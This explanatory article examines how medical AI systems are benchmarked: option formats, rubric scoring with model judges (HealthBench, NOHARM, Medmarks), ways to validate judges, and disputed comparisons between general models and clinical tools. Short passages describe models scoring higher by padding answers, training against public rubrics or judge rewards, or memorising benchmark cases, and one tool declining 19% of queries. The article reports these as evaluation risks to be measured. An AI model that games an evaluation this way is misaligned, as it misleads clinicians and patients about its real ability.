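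Both descriptions are accurate. Multiple-choice scores are closer to the maximum, so the same relative advantage produces a smaller gap in points. The 13.4 points matter to a hospital that expects clinicians to ask open questions, because they represent additional wrong answers. But the wider gap is not evidence that small models depend more on the options.

### Harder formats that a program can still grade

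Free-text answers need a judge, which costs money and makes mistakes. In the September experiment, collecting the free-text answers from twelve models cost $18.85, while judging them and the reconstructed questions cost about $105. Several formats make a test harder but still let a simple program compare each response with the key.

Going from four options to ten lowers the blind-guessing score from 25% to 10%, and making the wrong options more plausible makes them harder to eliminate. OpenEvidence's Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, which leaves room for higher scores.

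A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish weaker models. On the image version, which has five options per question, Qwen3.5-27B scored 42.9% in tests by Eltahir and colleagues. The other eight models scored between 22.7% and 29.8%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the benchmark barely separates them. New options can also introduce errors, as they did in MMLU-Pro.

**Rotated options.** In CircularEval, which Eltahir and colleagues describe, the evaluator asks a four-option question four times, shifting the options by one place each time. The system earns the mark only if it is right every time. A system that always answers C earns nothing, and one that guesses at random each time has a 1 in 256 chance of earning the mark.

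Rotating the answer options takes four times as many runs and removes a letter preference that strong models mostly no longer show. Systems can still eliminate wrong options and use wording cues, because the same four options appear every time. Requiring a correct answer in every rotation also magnifies random errors. A system with an independent 95% chance of success on each rotation would get all four right only 81% of the time.

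Flawed questions lower the ceiling further under this rule. A perfect system that guesses again at each rotation will almost never match the key every time on questions with missing information, so its expected score on MedQA falls from about 93.9% to about 92.7%.

Eltahir and colleagues instead pool the options of several related questions into one list, and the system assigns one option to each question. Three questions about the same body system with five options each produce a list of 15. A wrong option that was easy to eliminate for one question may now be a plausible answer to the other two.

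Each option may be used only once. With N questions and M options in the list, a random assignment is completely correct with probability

(M − N)! / M!.

With three questions and 15 pooled options, the chance of guessing all three answers correctly is 1 in 2,730, compared with 1 in 125 when each question has its own five options. The evaluator can make the test harder by pooling more questions, without writing new ones.

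A system that recognises each answer should score the same in both formats. Eltahir and colleagues therefore call the difference the "elimination credit", the marks that a system earned by ruling out a question's own wrong options. On the reading passages, this credit was 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24 for Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers filled the lists with unrelated wrong options, every text model scored at least as high as it had on the separate questions, so the length of the list did not cause the difference.

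They conclude that weak models gain the most from elimination, but their medical results don't follow that pattern. On the image version of MedXpertQA, the strongest of the nine models lost the most, falling from 42.9% to 34.9%. Gemma 3 27B fell only from 24.0% to 21.5%. A model that scores close to chance has few marks to lose, so a small drop doesn't mean it recognised its answers.

Pooling also assumes that only one option in the list answers each question. In medicine, "reassurance" or "CT scan" may be right for several patients, but a system can assign each option to only one of them. Eltahir and colleagues had language models search for such conflicts. A medical evaluator would also need clinicians to check them.

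| Format | Score from blind guessing | What it reduces | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten options | 10% | guessing, easy elimination | wording cues, familiarity, flawed key |
| Four options in every rotation | 0.4% | guessing, letter preference | elimination, wording cues, familiarity, flawed key |
| Three five-option questions pooled | 6.7% per question, 0.04% per group | guessing, elimination | familiarity, flawed key, some wording cues |
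| No options | close to 0% | guessing, elimination, wording cues | familiarity, flawed key, plus errors by the judge |

A flawed answer key distorts the score more when questions are scored in groups. If an evaluator randomly groups questions, 7.4% of which are flawed, only 79% of groups of three and 68% of groups of five will contain no flawed question. The evaluator should therefore audit the questions before grouping them.

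## Score open answers with rubrics and model judges

Comparing a free-text answer with one gold answer can mark a medically sound answer wrong, and it ignores everything else the system wrote. A patient who asks about a symptom also needs to know what to do next and when to seek urgent help. A rubric can cover these points. It is a list of weighted criteria, usually written by clinicians, and a grader decides whether the answer meets each one.

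The grader is now usually a model judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, because a single run of a large benchmark can require nearly 50,000 verdicts. Older automatic methods compared an answer's wording with a reference answer. *Medmarks* notes that these methods tended to fail when two texts said the same thing in different words. For example, "heart attack" could lose marks if the reference said "myocardial infarction".

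### One answer under five criteria

Suppose the man with painful urination and a negative urine culture describes his symptoms and his trip to Cancún to a system himself, and it replies:

"This sounds like chlamydia. Ask a sexual health clinic to test your urine for chlamydia and gonorrhoea. If you have antibiotics left over from an earlier illness, start them now."

An invented rubric for this conversation might have four criteria that earn points and one that loses them:

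| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names chlamydia as the likely cause | 8 | yes | 8 |
| Recommends testing for chlamydia and gonorrhoea | 7 | yes | 7 |
| Says that recent partners need testing or treatment | 6 | no | 0 |
| Says that fever or testicular pain needs prompt care | 5 | no | 0 |
| Suggests taking leftover antibiotics | −6 | yes | −6 |

The score is the total earned divided by all the positive points available:

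(8 + 7 − 6) / (8 + 7 + 6 + 5) = 9/26 = 34.6%.

Without its last sentence, the answer would score 15/26, or 57.7%. It would score the same if it kept the bad advice about antibiotics but also mentioned partners. An answer with all four good points and the bad advice would score 76.9%.

This scoring is compensatory, meaning that good advice in one place makes up for bad advice in another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, instead requires an answer to cover enough of its criteria to pass a threshold. A threshold stops many minor points from hiding a serious gap, but it also treats all answers on the same side of it alike. If the man's rubric required all four good points and no bad ones, every answer above would fail.

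### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark of this kind, in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, but language models wrote most of the conversations. Other conversations came from people trying to make models fail or were based on search queries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so a HealthBench score doesn't estimate how often a system answers ordinary patients well.

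*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion tests one specific expectation, such as a correct fact, a referral to emergency care or obedience to an instruction, and carries positive or negative points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 originally judged whether an answer met each criterion. The arithmetic is the same as in the example above, and the benchmark's score is the average over conversations.

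OpenAI checked the judge by comparing its verdicts with physicians' on the same answers. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a free version of the benchmark, includes this comparison as a separate test, so anyone who uses a different judge can repeat it.

HealthBench also measures reliability by taking the lowest score from several runs of each conversation and averaging these minimums across conversations. Suppose the system answers the man three times and includes the advice about antibiotics in only one answer, which scores 34.6%, while the other two score 57.7%. The average is 50.0%, but the worst-of-three score is 34.6%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case scores on HealthBench were a third lower than average ones, and that behaviour in emergencies was among the unreliable areas.

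A worst-of-several score should include the number of runs, because the minimum can fall but never rise as runs are added. It is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, since a single wrongly low grade can set the minimum. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of overlooking a point each time an answer makes it, there is a 40% chance that it will overlook the point at least once in ten equally good answers.

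OpenAI also released two smaller versions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes HealthBench Hard as 1,000 especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus as a set limited to highly validated criteria, which means that at least two physicians endorsed each one. In 2025 OpenAI published these scores, in per cent:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
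|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 54.3 | 25.5 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-5's "HealthBench score" could mean 67%, 46% or 96%. GPT-4o scored zero on HealthBench Hard, but parts of its answers may still have been useful, because penalties can cancel the points an answer earns and the scoring turns a negative average into zero.

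The Consensus version was already close to saturation in 2025. Six of the seven models scored above 91%, and a smaller model came first. The Hard version still separated the models clearly, but it has the same weakness as a list of missed MedQA questions. An unreasonable or overly vague criterion also makes a conversation hard, so selecting difficult conversations probably selects disputed criteria.

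### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional (2026) tests questions from clinicians rather than patients. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the benchmark in a larger collection, describes it as 525 tasks in which a system writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. The tasks cover patient-care advice, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and rubrics, and other physicians reviewed them in several stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*.

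The human baseline is better than those for MedQA. OpenAI asked physicians to answer tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects benchmark results, listed these scores in late May 2026:

| Source of the answers | Score on all 525 tasks |
|---|---|
| MDIA v1.0.53 | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
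| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

These scores are points out of 100, not percentages of correct answers. They are well below the perfect MedQA score that Bruce (2026) reported for Darwin in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

ChatGPT for Clinicians runs on GPT-5.4 but scored 10.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone. The prompts and tools around a model can therefore change the score by more than the 4.4-point gap between the model and the physicians. If scores on individual tasks vary by about 30 points around their mean, each average has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

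The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* puts the comparison with physicians in its headline. Physicians' answers scored lower, but this may be because they gave worse advice or because they left out points that a colleague would take for granted and that the rubric rewards. Other physicians could help distinguish these explanations by comparing the answers without the rubric and without knowing who wrote them.

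### NOHARM

In HealthBench, a dangerous sentence is one deduction among many points. NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) instead measures how often a system's advice could harm a patient, and how badly. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They changed details to protect the patients and selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. They then made ten variants of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, for 1,100 tasks including the originals.

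To build the rubrics, the researchers had eight language models propose good and bad actions for each case. After merging similar proposals, they had 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action on a nine-point scale without seeing one another's ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
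| 9 | leaving it out could cause severe harm | 24 |
| 8 | leaving it out could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 | leaving it out could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 4–6 | uncertain | 1/3 |
| 3 | recommending it could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 2 | recommending it could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 1 | recommending it could cause severe harm | 24 |

An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it counts as moderate, with a weight of 8 instead of 24. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because the ranking of models stayed stable at nearby values, not because they had evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

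A model judge extracts the actions from an answer and matches them to the rubric. Two weighted shares then summarise the result. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer included, and precision is the share of its matched actions that were appropriate. The main score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a case has three appropriate actions with weights of 24, 8 and 1. One system recommends the first two and adds an inappropriate action with a weight of 8. Its recall is 32/33, its precision is 32/40, and its F1 is 88%. Another system recommends only the second and third actions, omitting the most important one. Its precision is 100% because it recommends nothing inappropriate, but its recall is 9/33, so its F1 is 43%.

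Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The automated runs took place in May and June 2026. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, though it is disputed whether such tools are better in general. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

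Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so the lowest error rate is best compared with 37% rather than 100%. In the other 63%, a system could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. The figures describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, not how often patients were injured.

Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on variants of the same case, so the 1,100 tasks provide only as much information as about 120 to 180 independent cases. This puts the margin of error around a rate of 2.9% at two to three percentage points.

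### Medmarks

*Medmarks* combines 30 public benchmarks. A program can grade 19 of them, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MedBullets and several tests of calculation or information extraction. The open-ended benchmarks include HealthBench and MedCaseReasoning, which tests diagnosis. For most of the open-ended benchmarks, two model judges from different developers grade every answer.

The benchmarks use different scales, so *Medmarks* ranks models by a weighted average of how often each one beats the others. This win rate depends on which models are compared. The first part of *Medmarks* compares 61 models in 71 configurations, while the second compares only 12 of the stronger ones, so a model can have a lower win rate in the second part without doing worse.

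In May 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the first part with a win rate of 66.3%, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 64.0%. GPT-5.2 led the open-ended part with 63.9%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 62.4%. Newer models have since replaced these leaders.

MedXpertQA was the hardest benchmark that a program could grade. Models averaged about 24% on it, compared with 78% on MedQA. Recent medical training usually helped, unlike in the 2024 comparisons. For example, MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 50.2%, while the general model it came from had 46.1%. Models tended to write more when they were wrong, probably because they reasoned longer about hard questions.

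Some results depended on the format. GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer, and the first version of the grading program marked correct choices as wrong. Option order can also still affect a strong model. On M-ARC, a small multiple-choice set, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points when the researchers shuffled the options but by only two when they repeated the same order.

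### What rubrics add

The NOHARM results are the best argument for rubrics, because most of the severe errors occurred when systems failed to recommend a needed action. A multiple-choice question can hardly reveal such an error because it lists the right action among the options. It also can't show whether a system asks for missing information, explains a risk clearly or tells a patient to call an ambulance.

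Rubrics also separate systems that are nearly tied on MedQA. On the Vals AI list, o1 leads GPT-5.1 by 0.14 points. On HealthBench, o1 scored 25 points lower than GPT-5 thinking, the predecessor of GPT-5.1, and 38 points lower on the Hard version. The two comparisons involve slightly different models, but the HealthBench gap is far too large for this difference to explain much of it.

The rankings in *Medmarks* show a similar difference. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first in the first part but eighth of 12 in the open-ended part. Baichuan M3, a large medical model, ranked below its general-purpose counterpart in the first part and above it in the second. For the ten models with published win rates in both parts, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.24. The sample is small, and comparing only strong models tends to lower the correlation, but the open-ended benchmarks evidently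 measure something the other scores don't.

The benchmark may be separating systems by something other than medical quality. GPT-5 mini, which helped judge nearly all of the open-ended answers, came from the same developer as the two leading models. Their higher scores may reflect better advice or the judge's bias toward their style. A benchmark that separates systems is useful only if clinicians would separate them in the same way.

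### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Scores still have an upper limit when a rubric replaces the answer key, but that limit now depends on whether graders agree that an answer meets a criterion and whether doctors agree that the criterion belongs in the rubric.

Wu and colleagues compared a model judge with three physicians, who made 1,410 judgements about whether answers contained particular actions. Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement, was 0.784 among the physicians and 0.804 between the model judge and the physicians. The model judge therefore agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

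A simple model shows what these numbers imply. Suppose every verdict is yes or no, half of the criteria are met, and graders make independent mistakes. If a physician's verdict is right with probability q, the agreement between two physicians is

κ = (2q − 1)².

An agreement of 0.784 between physicians gives q = 94.3%, where q is the share of verdicts a physician gets right. A perfect judge's agreement with a single physician would then be only √0.784, or 0.885, because the physician is sometimes wrong. The judge's measured agreement of 0.804 implies that its verdicts are right about 95.4% of the time.

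With that judge, a faultless answer would lose nearly 5% of its positive points, so the ceiling would be about 95%. With 11 criteria, the judge would get every verdict right only about 60% of the time. These figures are rough because NOHARM also allows "partially addressed" as a verdict, and they are too optimistic if the physicians share some mistakes.

The second kind of disagreement can lower the ceiling further. Suppose a fifth of the positive points are for criteria that only half of competent doctors consider necessary. A good answer that meets half of these criteria loses ten points before the judge makes any mistakes, and the ceiling falls to about 86%. Nobody has measured this share for HealthBench Professional, but the physicians' score of 43.7 is consistent with its rubrics having many such criteria.

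As with faulty gold answers, a system can score above this ceiling without giving better advice, by including every test and warning that a rubric writer might want.

Doctors can agree that a step is right and still disagree about how much a system should lose for omitting it. When physicians wrote NOHARM's rubrics, all three ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 meet that standard, but they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, with weights of 1, 8 and 24.

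### Length, missing answers and related judges

A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, and it loses points only if it meets a negative one. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length. Length doesn't fully explain high scores there, since MDIA v1.0.53 scored one point more than v1.0.50 with answers that were more than a third shorter on average.

On NOHARM, general models scored higher when the prompt asked for a comprehensive plan, while the clinical tools scored lower. Wu and colleagues also subtracted marks for long answers, and the models' ranking hardly changed. However, they penalized only answers longer than the longest expert reference, so the test doesn't rule out an advantage for longer answers below that limit.

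The judge also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. This matters when comparing models with physicians, because doctors leave much unsaid when they write to each other. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for the NOHARM cases. They scored higher with AI assistance than without it, but still lower than leading models working alone. Many of the omissions on NOHARM concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians and models may not have treated as part of the task.

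A rubric can also miss valid or dangerous advice that its writers didn't foresee. NOHARM's precision counts only actions that match the rubric, so a harmful suggestion that none of the eight models proposed doesn't lower it. Letting the judge use its own medical knowledge could help, but it makes the standard less predictable. *Medmarks* found that some newer judges could correct poor reference answers, and calls this both a benefit and a problem.

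Model judges may give higher scores to models related to them. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 graded the physicians' answers, and OpenAI developed both the benchmark and two of the three systems in the table. This doesn't show that the comparison is biased, but a judge from another developer would make it more convincing. The NOHARM results are somewhat reassuring, because judges from Google and Anthropic still gave OpenAI's models the highest marks among general models. However, judges from different developers can share a bias, such as giving higher marks to neatly organised answers.

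### Training on public rubrics

A model may gain more from having seen a rubric than from having seen an exam question, because the rubric lists everything an answer should contain. The HealthBench data and grading method are public. Developers can also use a judge's marks as the reward when they train a model. *Medmarks* supplies eight benchmarks for training, including MedCaseReasoning, which uses a model judge. A model trained this way may get better at medicine, or may just learn to write answers that the judge marks highly.

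Successive versions of MDIA scored 52.2, 58.5, 61.7 and 62.7 on HealthBench Professional. The developers may have improved the system's advice, adapted it to the benchmark's 525 tasks, or both. A score on new tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

Wu and colleagues kept 70% of the NOHARM cases private and tested whether they could detect training on the other 30%. They gave one model the public cases with the recommended actions and trained another to memorise them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed this pattern. The experiment shows that a private set can expose crude memorisation, but a model that has learned the general style of the rubrics would score higher on both sets.

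### How to validate a judge

A judge that works well on one benchmark may fail on another, so the evaluator should test it on the rubric and the kinds of answers that it will grade:

1. **Collect blinded verdicts from clinicians.** Draw several hundred pairs of an answer and a criterion, spread over many conversations and all the systems. At least two clinicians should decide independently whether the answer meets the criterion, without seeing the judge's verdict or the system's name. With 400 verdicts and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about three points, or more if many verdicts come from the same answers.
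2. **Correct the agreement for chance.** Suppose a physician and a judge each mark 80% of criteria as met. They would agree 68% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. Report the agreement between the clinicians next to it, along with the judge's error rates for met and unmet criteria.
3. **Include answers with a known result.** Have clinicians write good answers and damaged copies, for example with a wrong dose or a missing warning. The judge should change the relevant verdicts and no others. Rewording an answer or adding harmless filler shouldn't change any verdict.
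4. **Use a second judge from another developer.** Repeat the whole comparison with it and check whether the ranking holds. Wu and colleagues replaced their judge's final review step with two other models and found similar agreement with physicians (0.816 and 0.801). But the same Google model had extracted and matched the actions each time, so an error in those steps could affect all three results.
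5. **Calculate the judge's errors separately for each system.** Suppose systems A and B both meet 60% of equally weighted criteria, and the judge wrongly credits 5% of A's unmet criteria but 15% of B's. B then gains a false lead of four points, even if the judge's overall agreement with the clinicians is high.

Evaluators should report the exact subset, the judge's version and its prompt with each published score. *Medmarks* replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 mini on HealthBench because the original judge was slow and expensive. The choice is reasonable, but the resulting scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

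If two systems have similar scores, the evaluator should spend most of the remaining clinician time on the criteria where the systems received different verdicts, since only those account for the gap in scores. For each of these criteria, a clinician who doesn't know which system wrote which answer can decide whether the difference is real and whether it would matter to the patient.

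## Compare benchmark scores with clinical work

Exam questions and rubrics both test how a system answers a prompt that someone has prepared. The MedQA question about the man with painful urination already mentions his trip to Cancún, includes a urine culture and omits most irrelevant details. In a clinic, someone has to ask about the trip, order the culture and work out which details matter, and the man may not mention the woman he met at the bar. A system with a higher MedQA score may or may not help him more. Researchers have looked for evidence on this in published studies, doctors' ratings of answers to real questions, experiments with users and, so far rarely, working clinics.

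### How well benchmark scores predict other evaluations

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, gathered 702 results for 85 language models from 168 studies. Each study had tested at least three models on a clinical task. For each task, they compared how the models ranked on it with how the models ranked on a benchmark. They gave larger evaluations more weight when combining the results.

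MedQA predicted clinical performance best, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's tau, a second measure, was 0.52, so ignoring ties, the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation varied widely between types of task:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
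|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 |

The term "clinical performance" overstates what these studies measured. Quizzes and board exams made up 39% of the results, written cases made up another 39%, and two thirds of all results came from multiple-choice questions. The correlation was 0.76 for tasks based on board exams but only 0.54 for written cases, so the overall figure partly reflects agreement between exams. Question format mattered less, as MedQA predicted experts' ratings of answers (0.55) almost as well as it predicted multiple-choice results (0.60).

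Tests with no medical content were nearly as predictive as MedQA. The correlation was 0.54 for GSM8K (school mathematics) and 0.52 for HumanEval (programming). Much of MedQA's predictive power therefore probably comes from general ability. PubMedQA, which has medical content, had a correlation of only 0.39.

All these estimates are rough. The average task compared only 3.6 models, and with three models a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores from each model's other results. When they tested this method on known scores, it was off by about two points on average. An error that size hardly matters for models 30 points apart, but it would hide the differences between today's top models.

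### Why the correlation may be weaker among leading systems

The models in this analysis ranged from early 7-billion-parameter systems to GPT-4o, and the analysis predates most reasoning models. A correlation across such a wide range can nearly disappear within a narrow part of it. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

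Suppose clinical performance rises linearly with MedQA scores, with the same scatter at every score, and the leading systems' scores vary a fifth as much as the whole group's. The correlation would then fall from 0.59 in the whole group to about 0.14 among the leading systems. Sampling error and flawed questions would weaken it further, because they account for a larger share of the differences between the leading systems' scores.

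A recent Chinese benchmark shows that a nearly perfect score can reveal very little. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems at three levels. At the first level, the system must state what a guideline recommends. At the second, it receives a description of a patient, the clinical question and the facts needed to answer it. At the third, it receives a patient's full laboratory report without being told what the problem is.

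On the first level, every system answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 questions correctly. The systems earned 29% to 66% of the available points on the second level and 18% to 45% on the third. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on the second level and first on the third. The rank correlation between these two levels was 0.19, but with ten systems the true value could be from −0.51 to 0.73.

The low scores don't all reflect bad advice. Some criteria required the system to name the guideline behind its conclusion, usually a Chinese one, although the prompt hadn't asked for a source. The researchers also didn't test doctors, so we don't know how well a doctor would score. But a hospital with only the guideline scores would have had no basis for choosing among these systems.

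### General models against clinical tools

Hospitals often have to choose between a general-purpose model and a tool built for clinicians. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two clinical tools that search medical sources, on 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 12 June 2026, with newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and a third stage based on real questions.

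For that stage, the researchers took 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its internal GPT assistant. Twelve doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

The table gives the average for each group. The first two rows come from the 2025 version and the third comes from the revised version, so the general models differ. The last two columns give the share of available marks each group lost.

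| Stage | General models | Clinical tools | Lost by general models | Lost by clinical tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.1% | 89.0% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| HealthBench | 91.7% | 74.8% | 8.3% | 25.2% |
| Real queries (scale of 1 to 4) | 3.56 | 3.21 | 14.7% | 26.5% |

On average, the clinical tools lost about 1.9 times as many marks as the general models on MedQA, 3 times as many on HealthBench and 1.8 times as many on the real queries. The ratio was largest on HealthBench, although the three scales aren't equivalent. Some individual scores were close despite the difference in averages. On MedQA, the difference between OpenEvidence (89.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (91.4%) was not significant.

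When doctors rated answers to the real queries, their agreement on single answers was only slightly better than chance, but all twelve gave the general models higher average ratings than the clinical tools. The doctors did not flag significantly more harmful content or invented facts in any one system's answers than in the others'. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models and OpenEvidence declined 1% to 3%.

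OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84. If its overall score of 3.24 is the plain average of the four ratings, the other three averaged 3.37. Raising clarity to that level would narrow OpenEvidence's 0.32-point gap to the general models by about 0.13 points. A hospital that cares mainly about correctness should therefore look at the separate ratings.

### The dispute over the comparison

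The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that the doctors' ratings were added after the first submission, which used only the two public benchmarks and had an OpenAI model as the only judge. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had developed HealthBench as well as the judge and one of the leading systems. The reviewer also pointed out that the models might have seen the questions in training, and that the researchers had used the clinical tools through a browser but the general models through an API.

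The researchers responded by adding the real queries and replacing the single judge with a majority vote of three models. They also dropped the statistical tests that compared the two groups as a whole. They kept the browser access, saying that the clinical tools offered no public API. The three new judges were the same general models they were testing, which the researchers acknowledged could introduce bias. In the second round, the reviewer still wanted the doctors' ratings to be the main evidence, with HealthBench as a supplement.

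Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* recounts similar objections that OpenEvidence made after publication. The company said that other models had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers. It also said that HealthBench largely rewards arbitrary matters of style, and gave an example in which its answer scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header.

The company also alleged a conflict of interest. According to Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the company said the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. It called for a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests under the rules of the hospital and the journal. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and could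 not be reproduced because the researchers had published only some of the real queries.

Familiarity could explain much of the five-point gap on MedQA if it adds up to four points to a leading model's score, but it can't explain the gap on hospital queries that were never public. The complaint about style fits the unusually large gap on HealthBench, which also includes many conversations with patients, while the clinical tools write for professionals. The alleged conflict of interest is a reason to repeat the study independently, but it doesn't show that twelve blinded doctors rated the answers wrongly.

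Less than three months after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence promoted its Darwin model's perfect MedQA score, which Bruce reported. That promotion is hard to reconcile with the company's criticism of MedQA.

### A second comparison with the opposite result

Later in June 2026, another group published a comparison that OpenEvidence won. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence. They asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers in their own specialty, again without knowing which system wrote each one.

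Doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the rest. Across all opponents, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. The difference between wins and losses was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and −21.1 points for GPT-5.5.

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

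| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | a hospital's GPT assistant | OpenEvidence |
| Doctors | 12, not matched to the topic | 149, matched by specialty |
| Rating | each answer on its own | two answers side by side |
| Access to OpenEvidence | browser | API |
| Who collected the ratings | the researchers | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the questions came from the kind of system that won. Clinicians may take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a doctor Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. A test made up of simple lookups would then favour a different tool from a test made up of hard cases.

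The source of the questions can't fully explain the difference, though. Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, on which OpenEvidence led for accuracy by 14.1 points. In the earlier comparison, OpenEvidence had the lowest HealthBench score of all five systems. The model versions had changed between the two comparisons, and so had the grading, from a rubric and a model judge to doctors' preferences. Doctors' preferences have their own bias toward longer answers. All four systems won more often than they lost on accuracy when their answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

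Participation is another weakness. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors and paid those who took part, but only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the respondents already had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among doctors without accounts, but still significant for usefulness, sources, verifiability and completeness.

The most informative next step would be for one independent panel to rate all the systems on both sets of questions. This would show whether the questions or the grading caused the reversal. Until then, neither study shows which kind of system is better for clinicians in general.

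### When people use the system

Both comparisons judged written answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues at Oxford instead tested what members of the public did with a model's help. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Each participant imagined having a medical problem at home, and those assigned a model could exchange as many messages with it as they liked.

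The participants then chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors who helped write the ten scenarios had agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the scenarios beforehand, listed the relevant conditions.

The models did well when they worked through the scenarios alone, but people using them did not. A model can therefore have the necessary medical knowledge without the user benefiting from it. The user may leave out an important symptom and the model may not ask about it, or the user may overlook the right suggestion among several.

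Suppose a model gives the right advice 90% of the time when it has all the facts. If users supply those facts 70% of the time and follow good advice 80% of the time, about 50% of users make the right decision. Raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 95% would add less than three percentage points to that result, while getting users to supply the facts 85% of the time would add about eleven.

Trained users can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work on written cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the rates were 85.3% and 0%.

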